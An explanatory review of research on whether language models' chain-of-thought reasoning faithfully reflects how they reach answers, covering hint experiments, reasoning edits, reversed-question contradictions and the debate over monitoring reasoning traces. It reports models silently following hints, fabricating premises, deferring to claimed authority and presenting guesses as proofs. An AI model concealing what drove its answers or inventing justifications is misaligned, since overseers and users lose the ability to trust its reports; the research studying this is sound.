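# Can a language model's stated reasoning be trusted, and how far can its conclusions be controlled through training data and architecture?

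## How a language model reaches a conclusion, and what it means to explain one

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each fragment of text that could come next. Chat assistants and coding agents such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Many of them write out reasoning before they answer, and nearly all will give reasons on request. This text may not describe how the model reached its answer, even though it reads as if it does. The developers cannot simply look up the true account, because they did not write the rule that turns a question into an answer; a training process produced it from data.

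The two questions are whether a model's stated reasons deserve trust and how far its developers can control its conclusions through training data and architecture. A "conclusion" here is whatever a model ends up asserting, choosing or doing in response to an input.

### What developers choose and what training produces

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies and combines lists of numbers. The numbers it multiplies by, called parameters, are fixed once training ends. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, vary with the input. Attention lets the calculation at one position in the text draw on activations at earlier positions. Text enters and leaves as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The larger of the two models in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026)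 has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

Training begins with pretraining. An optimisation algorithm runs through an enormous body of text and nudges the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and parameters $\theta$, the quantity it lowers is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

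DeepSeek-V4-Pro went through 33 trillion tokens in this way. The result continues text fluently, but it is not yet much of an assistant.

The later stages are easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, comes after pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, which writes out reasoning before it answers, was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026). It was then trained on some 200,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own responses and a score determines which of them become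 more probable. For a mathematics problem, the score can simply be whether the final answer is right. The sister model, "Instruct", goes through similar stages but learns to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

None of these stages compares a reasoning trace with the computation behind it. Fine-tuning on another model's traces teaches a model to imitate them. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), current training that scores the final answer rewards neither correct intermediate steps nor the disclosure of reasoning. The traces may still help the model reach its answer. If writing down a subtotal makes the right total more likely, reinforcement learning will favour writing it down.

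Developers influence a model's conclusions indirectly, through its architecture, training data and reward. DeepSeek's engineers, for instance, force certain matrices between layers to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to one, which stops signals from growing uncontrollably as they pass through the network. This constraint affects how signals travel but doesn't determine what the network will compute about rivers or loan applications. Data and reward influence that more directly, but they still don't fully determine which rule the model learns, because many rules can fit the same training data and give different answers on other inputs (the problem of underdetermination).

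### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks which river is longer, the Rhine or the Elbe. The program cuts the question into tokens, turns each into a list of numbers and passes the lists up through the layers. The activations at the last position yield a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The model writes, token by token, that the Rhine is about 1,230 kilometres long and the Elbe about 1,090, and then answers that the Rhine is longer.

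This kind of intermediate text is called a chain of thought. When the model produces the answer, the two figures are part of its input and can affect the answer. The question is also still in the input, and the model can access it directly through attention. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes this using a prompt $P$, a chain of thought $C$ and an answer $A$. Information can run $P \to C \to A$, through the written reasoning, or straight from $P$ to $A$. A standard transformer leaves both routes open, and a reader of the text cannot tell which one the answer depended on.

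One pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, and Korbak (2025) argues in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that this limit forces transformers to put their reasoning into words when a task is hard. Comparing two well-known rivers is easy enough that a model could plausibly do it without writing anything, so the presence of two sensible figures is weak evidence that the model needed them.

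Suppose the user then asks, "Why the Rhine?" The model generates its explanation with its own answer already in the input. The explanation cannot have caused that answer, though it may still describe the cause correctly. A chain of thought comes before the answer and so could have caused it, but its position doesn't show that it did. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning generated after the conclusion is settled, which can include reasoning written before the answer. The same paper adds that post-hoc reasoning may be faithful and that other reasoning may be unfaithful. "Stated reasoning" will refer to both the chain of thought and the explanation given on request.

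Users often see neither a model's activations nor its raw reasoning trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four things an observer might have: the activations, the raw trace, a summary or filtered version of the trace, and an explanation written for the user. A provider's summary can omit hedges and reversals in the raw trace, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Findings about raw traces therefore don't necessarily apply to the "thinking" panel of a commercial product.

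### Four properties of an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers had been conflating: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Their worst case is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that misrepresents how the model reached it.

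Jacovi and Goldberg argue against measuring faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right or helps them. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be helpful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could tell from the highlights whether an answer was correct, but the highlights would reflect nothing about how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it is always possible to find counterexamples. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is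 faithful enough for a given purpose on a given kind of input.

Completeness is the degree to which stated reasoning mentions every factor that affected the conclusion. An account can leave a factor out and still be accurate about the ones it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that much research treats omission as proof of unfaithfulness. They argue that some omission is inevitable when a few sentences summarise a widely distributed computation. Their logic is right, but the omitted factor may be the one an overseer most wanted to know about. If a model switches its answer because a user says her teacher favours the Elbe, an accurate list of the other considerations still leaves out the reason for the switch.

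Jia and colleagues define a chain of thought as complete when, once it is known, the prompt carries almost no further information about the answer, $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. This is close to the ordinary definition but not identical. If the teacher's preference leads the model to write down an inflated length for the Elbe, and the answer follows from that figure, the prompt adds nothing once the figure is known. The formula then counts the chain of thought as complete although it never mentions the teacher. Zaman and Srivastava found cases like this, in which hints acted partly through chains of thought that did not mention them. In what follows, completeness means that the chain of thought mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

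METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, uses "monitorability" for whatever makes a system easier or harder to monitor. More exactly, it is how well an observer can tell a given fact about a model's behaviour from its actions, its reasoning text or its internal states. It therefore depends on the observer. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some code, another model's analysis of whether the code was vulnerable, and the reference answer. On 59 held-out tasks, the jury graded one model's analyses correctly 42 per cent of the time, while always choosing the most common grade would have been right 53 per cent of the time. In one case the analysis blamed a buffer overflow on null characters inside a string, which is impossible in that code, and all three jurors accepted it. The sample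 is small, and a better jury might do well. The jury misjudged the code, so the result is not evidence about whether the analysis reflected the computation that produced it.

The two properties also need different measurements. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) scores faithfulness by how much better a predictor guesses the model's answer to a similar question after reading the chain of thought. It tests monitorability by changing something that alters the answer, then checking whether a monitor can detect the change's influence from the chain of thought alone.

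Distinguishing them resolves part of a public disagreement. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, concludes that nobody should use chains of thought to ensure safety, because they do not faithfully show what the model is doing. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose signatories include researchers at several leading AI companies, grants that monitoring chains of thought misses some misbehaviour but recommends investing in it alongside other methods. A trace that is unfaithful in many respects can still reveal a plan to cheat, though a trace that reveals no such plan does not prove there was none.

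### Three ways to arrive at the Rhine

The two figures may have produced the answer. In that case, the network retrieved the lengths and wrote them down, and the calculation at the answer position compared them. The model would then have answered "the Elbe" if the text had given the Elbe's length as 1,390 kilometres.

The model may instead have reached its answer before it wrote the first figure. Perhaps the training text calls the Rhine one of Europe's great rivers more often than it does the Elbe, and that association shifted the activations towards "Rhine" while the model was still processing the question. In that case the figures are true and are a good reason for the answer, but they didn't produce it, so changing them would not change the answer.

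The remaining possibility is that the model makes up a reason to fit its answer. Say the user asks instead, "Is the Elbe longer than the Rhine?", and something in the form of the question biases the model towards yes. It writes, falsely, that the Elbe is 1,290 kilometres long and answers yes. The argument is valid, but the model made up the premise to support the conclusion. Editing the figure might still change the answer, if the bias affected the answer through the false figure. So showing that the answer depends on the written reasoning, a property Jia and colleagues call necessity, does not rule out fabrication.

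In the first two cases the text can be identical. A reader can detect the third only by checking the lengths or reversing the question. Arcuschin and colleagues did the latter with 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the response they reproduce, it reasoned from which hemisphere each place is in. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, and in the reproduced response it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

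Under fairly strict criteria for a systematic contradiction, the rate among models from 2024 and early 2025 ranged from 13.49 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. These contradictions don't necessarily show that the stated reasoning was fabricated. Rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and if a wrongly recalled fact then produces the answer, the model has made an ordinary error and its stated reason is the real one. That cannot explain the pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which made up a median of 18 per cent of the contradictory pairs among the eight models with enough of them to analyse. In about half the contradictory pairs, only the facts changed. The case for fabrication is weaker in those pairs, though traces of the bias did appear in activations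 before the reasoning began.

### Prediction, cause and assurance

Someone who had the training data could very likely have predicted that the model would say "the Rhine", because the lengths of large rivers appear in many documents and the documents agree on which is longer. They could have made that prediction without knowing which of the three routes the model took.

After a model has given a particular answer, it may be possible to establish what caused it, even if nobody could have predicted it. For example, an investigator might trace a bizarre reply to one odd phrase in the prompt that nobody would have thought to check.

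Neither a correct prediction nor a known cause gives much assurance by itself about a model's future conclusions. A model that compared the lengths of the Rhine and the Elbe in the approved way may still rely on reputation when the rivers are obscure, and how it handles rivers is little evidence of how it handles medical records. A developer needs this assurance to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

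Researchers have studied these questions by adding cues to prompts, editing the written reasoning, reading and altering activations, planting a known cause to see whether their methods recover it, training models on controlled data, observing how released models behave, and proving theorems. Several of these methods depend on features of current systems, such as reasoning in readable text, that the UK AI Security Institute warns may not last.

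## Experiments that add a cue to the question and check whether the model mentions it

In the earlier example, a user asks whether the Rhine or the Elbe is longer and says that her teacher favours the Elbe. The model answers "the Rhine" without the remark and "the Elbe" with it. The remark is the only difference between the two prompts, so it very probably caused the switch, and anyone can check whether the explanation mentions the teacher. An experimenter who adds such a remark knows part of the true cause without looking inside the model. Most published claims that chains of thought are unfaithful rest on this kind of experiment, as Zaman and Srivastava point out while criticising it.

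### From two prompts to a rate

The cue test usually uses multiple-choice questions. The experimenter records the model's answer to a question, then asks the question again with a hint that points to a different option, for example "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". She keeps only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. The acknowledgement rate is the share of explanations in those cases that mention the hint.

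Take 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint in place, 240 answers move to the hinted option, and 90 of those 240 explanations mention the hint, which gives a rate of 37.5 per cent. Some of the 240 would have moved anyway, because models choose their words partly at random and any change of wording can tip a close decision. The two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one give an idea of how many. If 80 answers moved to one of those two, that is 40 per option, and about 40 answers presumably landed on the hinted option by the same accident. The hint then accounts for 200 switches. If none of the accidental switchers mentioned it, the corrected rate is 90 out of 200, or 45 per cent. With $k$ options, $h$ moves to the hinted option, $o$ moves to other options and $m$ mentions, the corrected rate is

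$$A = \frac{m}{h - o/(k-2)}.$$

The correction depends on assumptions that may not hold. An explanation can mention a hint that made no difference to the answer, and if this happened in all 40 accidental switches, the true rate is 50 out of 200, or 25 per cent. Accidental switches also won't spread evenly over the options when the hint is correct, because a capable model that got a question wrong will often get it right on a second try without the hint. Asking the question several times without the hint would measure accidental switching directly, but would require more runs.

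Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, neither of which was trained to reason at length before answering, on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which people had outperformed language models. Cornish and Rogers (2025) describe two of the cues in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Turpin and colleagues either rearranged the worked examples at the top of the prompt so that the right answer was always (A), or suggested an answer. The cues shifted the models' answers, and the models gave plausible explanations that didn't mention them.

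In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test on models trained to reason at length. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Some of the hints were correct, according to Anthropic's announcement of the paper, so the problem of uneven accidental switching applies here. Chen and colleagues add that their questions did not require written reasoning, so a hint could easily affect the answer without going through the written reasoning. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used the professor cue and found that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time.

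### Twelve models and five worded hints

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models from nine developers. The models have public weights and range from 7 to 685 billion parameters. He used 300 exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. For each question, Young picked one wrong option at random and made all six hints point to it.

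One hint used no words and only moved the target option to the top of the list. It changed just 186 answers and left no hint text for an explanation to mention, so Young excluded it from the main analysis. The five worded hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that contained them. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the hint was "load-bearing" in each explanation, meaning that the explanation relied on it to reach the answer.

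By this standard, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases overall. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation ($R^2 = 0.07$ against the logarithm of the parameters active for each token). QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3 and 81.0 per cent respectively. Young concludes that training method matters more than size. That may be right, but his 12 models also differ in data and developer, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences from those of training method.

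He did not correct for accidental switches. He set the models to pick the most probable token every time, which should remove most of the randomness. But when two answers are almost equally probable, adding a sentence to the prompt can still change which one the model picks, regardless of what the sentence says. The paper is a single-author preprint and credits some earlier work to the wrong people, but its counts add up and the data are public.

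The rates varied about as much by type of hint as by model. A second method of classifying the explanations gave quite different figures.

| Hint | What it told the model | Relied on the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Keyword match, or else a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
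| Metadata | A data tag labelled as the answer key gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young infers from the Sonnet figures that models seldom acknowledge social pressure but acknowledge rule-breaking more often. He suggests that training may discourage a model from admitting deference while encouraging it to flag anything that looks unethical. The figures in the other column don't support this idea, because the professor cue has the highest rate there.

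The two methods disagree because they count different things. The second method counted any explanation containing a phrase such as "Stanford professor" as an acknowledgement, and only the remaining explanations went to the panel, which applied the stricter test of reliance. An explanation that mentions the professor, works through the problem and arrives at his answer will pass the second method but may well fail the first. So almost every explanation in the professor cases mentioned him, but many did not give him as the reason for the answer. Even a mention gives a human reader some grounds for suspicion. The second method is closer to the acknowledgement rate defined above, which requires only a mention.

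Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), added a third classifier that used only keywords. On the same 10,276 cases, the keyword classifier gave a rate of 74.4 per cent, keywords plus the panel gave 82.6 and Sonnet gave 69.7. The gap between the panel method and Sonnet was 12.9 points overall and 30.6 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. On the professor hint, the classifiers agreed on individual cases barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

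In Young's table, the two classifiers rank some models very differently. Qwen3.5-27B is first of 12 by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think is ninth by the panel and third by Sonnet. This makes it hard to accept his claim that the ranking is stable even though the absolute rates are not. There is no hand-labelled sample to show which classifier is more accurate. Sonnet also read at most 8,000 characters of each chain of thought, with the middle cut out of longer ones. The median chain of thought from OLMo-3-7B-Think was 3,818 tokens, or roughly 15,000 characters in English, so Sonnet may have missed some mentions because they were in the text that was cut.

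### Thinking text and final answer

A hint may appear in a model's chain of thought but not in its answer to the user, or vice versa. Young used a simple keyword search and found hint-related words in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought and about 28.6 per cent of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with hint-related words in 93.0 per cent of its chains of thought and none of its answers.

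He examined this more closely in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), using the same runs with slightly different filtering. Of 10,506 cases in which the model gave the hinted wrong answer, 55.4 per cent had the keywords only in the thinking text, 32.4 per cent in both the thinking text and the answer, 0.5 per cent only in the answer and 11.8 per cent in neither. The model reported the professor hint most openly, with keywords in both places in 58.8 per cent of cases. For the hint about an earlier answer, the keywords appeared only in the thinking text in 72.2 per cent of cases.

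The prompt format offers a simpler explanation than Young's claim that the models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement. Every prompt told the model to think step by step and then give its final answer as a single letter, which leaves no room in the answer to mention a professor or anything else. The keyword lists in the second paper also include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation", which will sometimes appear in thousands of words of reasoning about science even when the model isn't discussing the hint. Both problems widen the gap between how often the thinking text and the answer are counted as mentioning the hint, but someone who saw only the answer would still have missed most of the hints that the thinking text revealed.

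### Helpful and harmful hints

All of these experiments include an explanation only if the hint changed the model's answer, which excludes cases where the hint matched the answer the model would have given anyway. Cornish and Rogers instead examined every response. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 puzzles about the order of objects, such as five birds on a branch, with clues about which sits left of which. Without hints, it solved all but one. Their strong hint was a line at the end of the prompt, styled as a developer's note, giving (A) as the correct answer. The note was correct for 146 puzzles and wrong for the other 299.

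DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the false note in 94.6 per cent of cases and the true note in 1.4 per cent (two puzzles out of 146). It mentioned a weaker hint, in which the user said she thought the answer was (A), in 29.8 per cent of cases when the hint was wrong and 4 per cent when it was right.

The answer seldom changed, so these percentages don't measure how often the model acknowledged a cue that changed its answer. The false note moved the answer from the correct option to (A) only 31 times, and the explanation mentioned the note in 30 of those cases. In one of those 30, the model concluded that the bird was a raven, which made (B) correct, said that the developer's note contradicted this, and answered (A) with a caveat about how one might count positions.

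DeepSeek-R1 has no single acknowledgement rate. It acknowledged the hint in 39 per cent of cases in the study by Chen, 59 per cent in that by Chua and Evans, 74.8 per cent in Young's, and 30 out of 31 in that by Cornish and Rogers. The wording of the hints probably accounts for a good part of the spread. Young notes that his hints are more explicit than Chen's, and his "unethical" hint tells the model to use the stolen answer, which makes it natural to mention. According to Cornish and Rogers, Chen and colleagues found that hints from illicit sources were especially likely to go unmentioned, whereas Young's were the most readily acknowledged of the five types. The studies also used different judges and perhaps different versions of the model. Cornish and Rogers used easy puzzles on which the false hint contradicts a finished proof, and it is difficult to get from the proof to the wrong answer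 in writing without mentioning the hint.

The true note changed the course of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning without changing its answer, and the reasoning almost never mentioned the note. On puzzles whose answer was (A), the model rechecked its reasoning 62.3 per cent of the time without a hint and 45.2 per cent of the time with the true note. On the other puzzles, where the note was false, rechecking rose from 62.9 to 99.7 per cent. Cornish and Rogers detected rechecking from phrases such as "double-check" and "alternatively", so strictly they measured what the model wrote about checking. They also argue that even if the model ignored a hint, a faithful account would report that choice, but this is a demanding standard, and the rechecking figures are better evidence. The standard cue test would have missed the true note's effect because the answer stayed the same. This is a concern for someone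 using a model to review job applications, because a remark that agrees with the model's first impression may reduce the scrutiny that the impression gets.

### Is leaving something out the same as being wrong?

Zaman and Srivastava object that omitting a hint does not prove an explanation unfaithful. To support this, they ran the cue test on three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three kinds of hint: an answer attributed to a Stanford professor, a metadata tag, and a black square that marked the right option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80 per cent of the explanations did not mention it. Zaman and Srivastava then tried to show in three ways that many of these explanations were still faithful.

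They began by applying two other measures to the explanations that had failed. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and passes the explanation if the answer changes (the next section covers such experiments). For Llama-3.2-3B under the professor hint, roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the failed explanations passed, and the other two models mostly stayed below 20 per cent. The other measure trains the model to forget a single reasoning step and passes the explanation if forgetting any step changes the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half passed. Both measures test whether the written reasoning affects the answer, while the cue test checks whether it mentions a particular influence. An explanation can easily do one without the other, so the disagreement is no reason to discount the cue test's result, though it does show that "unfaithful" is the wrong summary of that result.

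Their new measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ explanations mentions the hint. They drew 128 responses to each question. If $n$ of these switched to the hinted answer and $c$ of the $n$ mentioned the hint, then for that question

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Zaman and Srivastava reason that if a model omits the hint for lack of room, more attempts should turn up more mentions of it, whereas if its explanations are unfaithful, more attempts should make no difference. Under the professor hint, the score with 16 attempts (faithful@16) came close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B and stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. Under the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts made little difference.

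This inference does not follow. Suppose that a model mentions the professor in 13 per cent of its explanations. The chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 0.89. Such a model would therefore produce a curve that climbs to about 0.9, even if its omissions came from a trained habit of concealment. Sampling sixteen explanations is also different from producing one longer explanation, and the user normally gets only one. Faithful@k does distinguish hints that a model sometimes mentions from hints that it almost never mentions. The metadata tag and the black squares belong to the second group, which Zaman and Srivastava themselves regard as genuine unfaithfulness.

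Their third argument is much better. They compared the probability $p$ of the hinted answer when the model was given different combinations of question and chain of thought. Write $x$ for the plain question, $x_h$ for the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ for the chains of thought the model wrote in response to each. The direct effect, $p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$, is the effect of adding the hint while keeping the reasoning the same. The indirect effect, $p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$, is the effect of swapping in the reasoning written under the hint's influence while leaving the hint out of the question. For explanations that never mentioned the professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and task. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata tag, which gives the answer away, while the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

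So the unmentioned hint had often biased the reasoning, which then helped produce the answer. The view that the model settles on an answer first and justifies it afterward is therefore at best incomplete. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, reaches a similar view and offers two hypotheses about why the model leaves out the hint. The first is that statements in a chain of thought mostly serve to solve the problem, and mentioning the hint may not help with that. The second is that training could teach models to omit such things. The results of Cornish and Rogers fit the first hypothesis rather well, since a false note creates a conflict that the reasoning has to deal with and a true one doesn't.

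The objection shows that omitting the hint does not make an explanation false. A 25 per cent acknowledgement rate therefore does not mean that the other 75 per cent of the reasoning was made up. However, the objection does not help an overseer who needs to know about the hint. Reasoning biased by a hint is in one respect harder to police than reasoning written only for show, because every written step can be a real part of the working while the cause of the bias is not mentioned. The evidence for the objection also comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava expect their findings to carry over to larger models but lacked the resources to check.

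### Contradictions without a planted cue

Arcuschin and colleagues asked reversed pairs of questions, such as the pair about the Ajay River and the Argentine salt flat, without including a hint in the prompts. When a model's stated reasons contradict one another, it is hard to defend them as merely incomplete, so these questions provide evidence that the cue test does not.

Each model answered both versions of a question ten times. A pair counted only if the share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the versions, for example nine out of ten on one and three out of ten on the other. The model also had to lean towards "yes" or "no" across all similar questions, such as those about which book is shorter, and the errors had to go in the direction of that lean. Random mistakes will rarely meet all these criteria. When Arcuschin and colleagues drew 100 responses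 per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, 76 per cent of the flagged pairs were still flagged on average, so perhaps a quarter of the pairs for those models were noise. Letting the models answer "N/A" slightly reduced the contradictions for most models but did not eliminate them.

The rates that Arcuschin and colleagues found are not directly comparable with the higher failure rates in the cue tests, because the denominators differ. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs of questions, including the great majority on which no bias affected the answer, while the cue tests divide by only the answers that the cue changed. Nobody knows how many of the pairs were open to a yes-or-no bias, so one figure can't be converted into the other.

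Differences in ability don't fully explain the contradictions either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally accurate on the questions, but the newer model contradicted itself on 1.84 per cent of pairs and the older one on 0.45 per cent. Extended thinking with a budget of 1,024 tokens greatly reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, but raising the budget to 64,000 tokens increased it slightly. With the larger budget, the model hallucinated reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined for lack of information. Llama 3.1 70B, which had only been pretrained, had a rate of 3.25 per cent, compared with 2.09 per cent for a related model that had also been through the later stages of training. Those later stages can produce a tendency to please users, but the bias can't come entirely from that tendency.

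Arcuschin and colleagues say they measure behavioural faithfulness, which they describe as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation. A model that answers both versions of a question consistently may still have reached its answers in a way it didn't describe.

They also found a different kind of fault in answers to hard mathematics problems. Models sometimes reached a correct answer through a plainly illogical step and wrote up the result as though they had proved it. When shown the same step in a separate run, the model classified it as illogical. This doesn't establish that the model detected the flaw in the original run, since checking a step is often easier than producing a sound one. But the text presents a guess as a derivation, and a longer or more complete version would still be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

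## Experiments that change the written reasoning and watch the answer

Some experiments edit a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. For example, if a model comparing the lengths of the Rhine and the Elbe has written that the Elbe is 1,090 kilometres long, an experimenter can change the figure to 1,390, ask for the answer again and see whether it changes from the Rhine to the Elbe. Cue tests instead change the question and check whether the explanation mentions the change. Because these tests leave the written reasoning alone, the forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* calls the method of Turpin and colleagues observational.

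This kind of edit tests whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, not whether the reasoning mentions every influence on the answer. A model might write that it is following the teacher's opinion, yet give the same answer if someone deleted that sentence.

### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and blanking

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced four edits to a model's written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested the edits on a 175-billion-parameter chat model answering multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. The model's chains of thought averaged only four sentences, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but later studies still use the edits.

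In one edit, researchers cut the chain of thought short after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If that answer matched the one the model gave after the complete chain, the model did not need the remaining sentences to reach it. On the three easiest question sets, all elementary science, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with more than 60 per cent on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

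Another experiment inserted a mistake into the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30 per cent of a fictional people own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two and correctly answered 7.2 per cent. When 24 was changed to 20 in the written reasoning, the model got 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. An answer that changes with the mistake shows that the answer depends on the text, but an unchanged answer could mean either that the model ignored the text or that it read the text and corrected the error.

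The other two edits looked for computation that a reader would miss. In one, a second model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question. This should have lowered accuracy if the first model had hidden information in its choice of words, but accuracy hardly changed. In the other, Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, which have no content but give the network extra positions at which to compute. A gain in accuracy would have meant that the model was doing useful computation at those positions without writing it down, but they found no gain. Nobody had trained this model to use dots, so the result doesn't rule out that a model could learn to.

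A model's answers can depend heavily on its written reasoning even when the reasoning barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet AQuA was the only question set where the answers depended more on the reasoning. The reasoning on LogiQA must have corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong.

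Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight collections, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, models of every size relied more on the text when there were more numbers to add. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a capable model can often predict the answer confidently without writing anything. They also note that they had no independent knowledge of how the model really reasoned, so their edits can rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness, but passing all four tests does not establish that a chain of thought is faithful.

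### Easy questions and hard ones

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied the effect of difficulty on a much larger scale. They call a chain of thought "load-bearing" if it constrains the answer and "decorative" if it doesn't. Their main model was Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, which has 9 billion parameters. They took 7,691 questions that it had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They sorted the resulting 21,238 continuations by whether the final answer was wrong.

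| Collection | Accuracy before the edit | Wrong answers after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

These rates are not quite comparable, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the school mathematics but inserted false claims in the other two collections. They therefore also tested false claims in the school mathematics, which led to wrong answers only 6.5 per cent of the time, and altered numbers in multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, which did so 64.5 per cent of the time. They attribute 98.8 per cent of the variation that their regression explains to difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the kind of edit.

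That summary is too simple, because the effect also depends on the kind of edit. In the same multistep arithmetic, false claims caused wrong answers only 18.6 per cent of the time, a difference of 46 points between kinds of edit. An edit matters most when it corrupts something the problem uses. The scoring also inflated the figure for the hardest collection. Two people reread a random sample and put the rate of errors that followed from the edit at 24 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, 15 per cent on MMLU and zero on GSM8K. The collections stay in the same order, but the gap between the two harder ones is considerably smaller.

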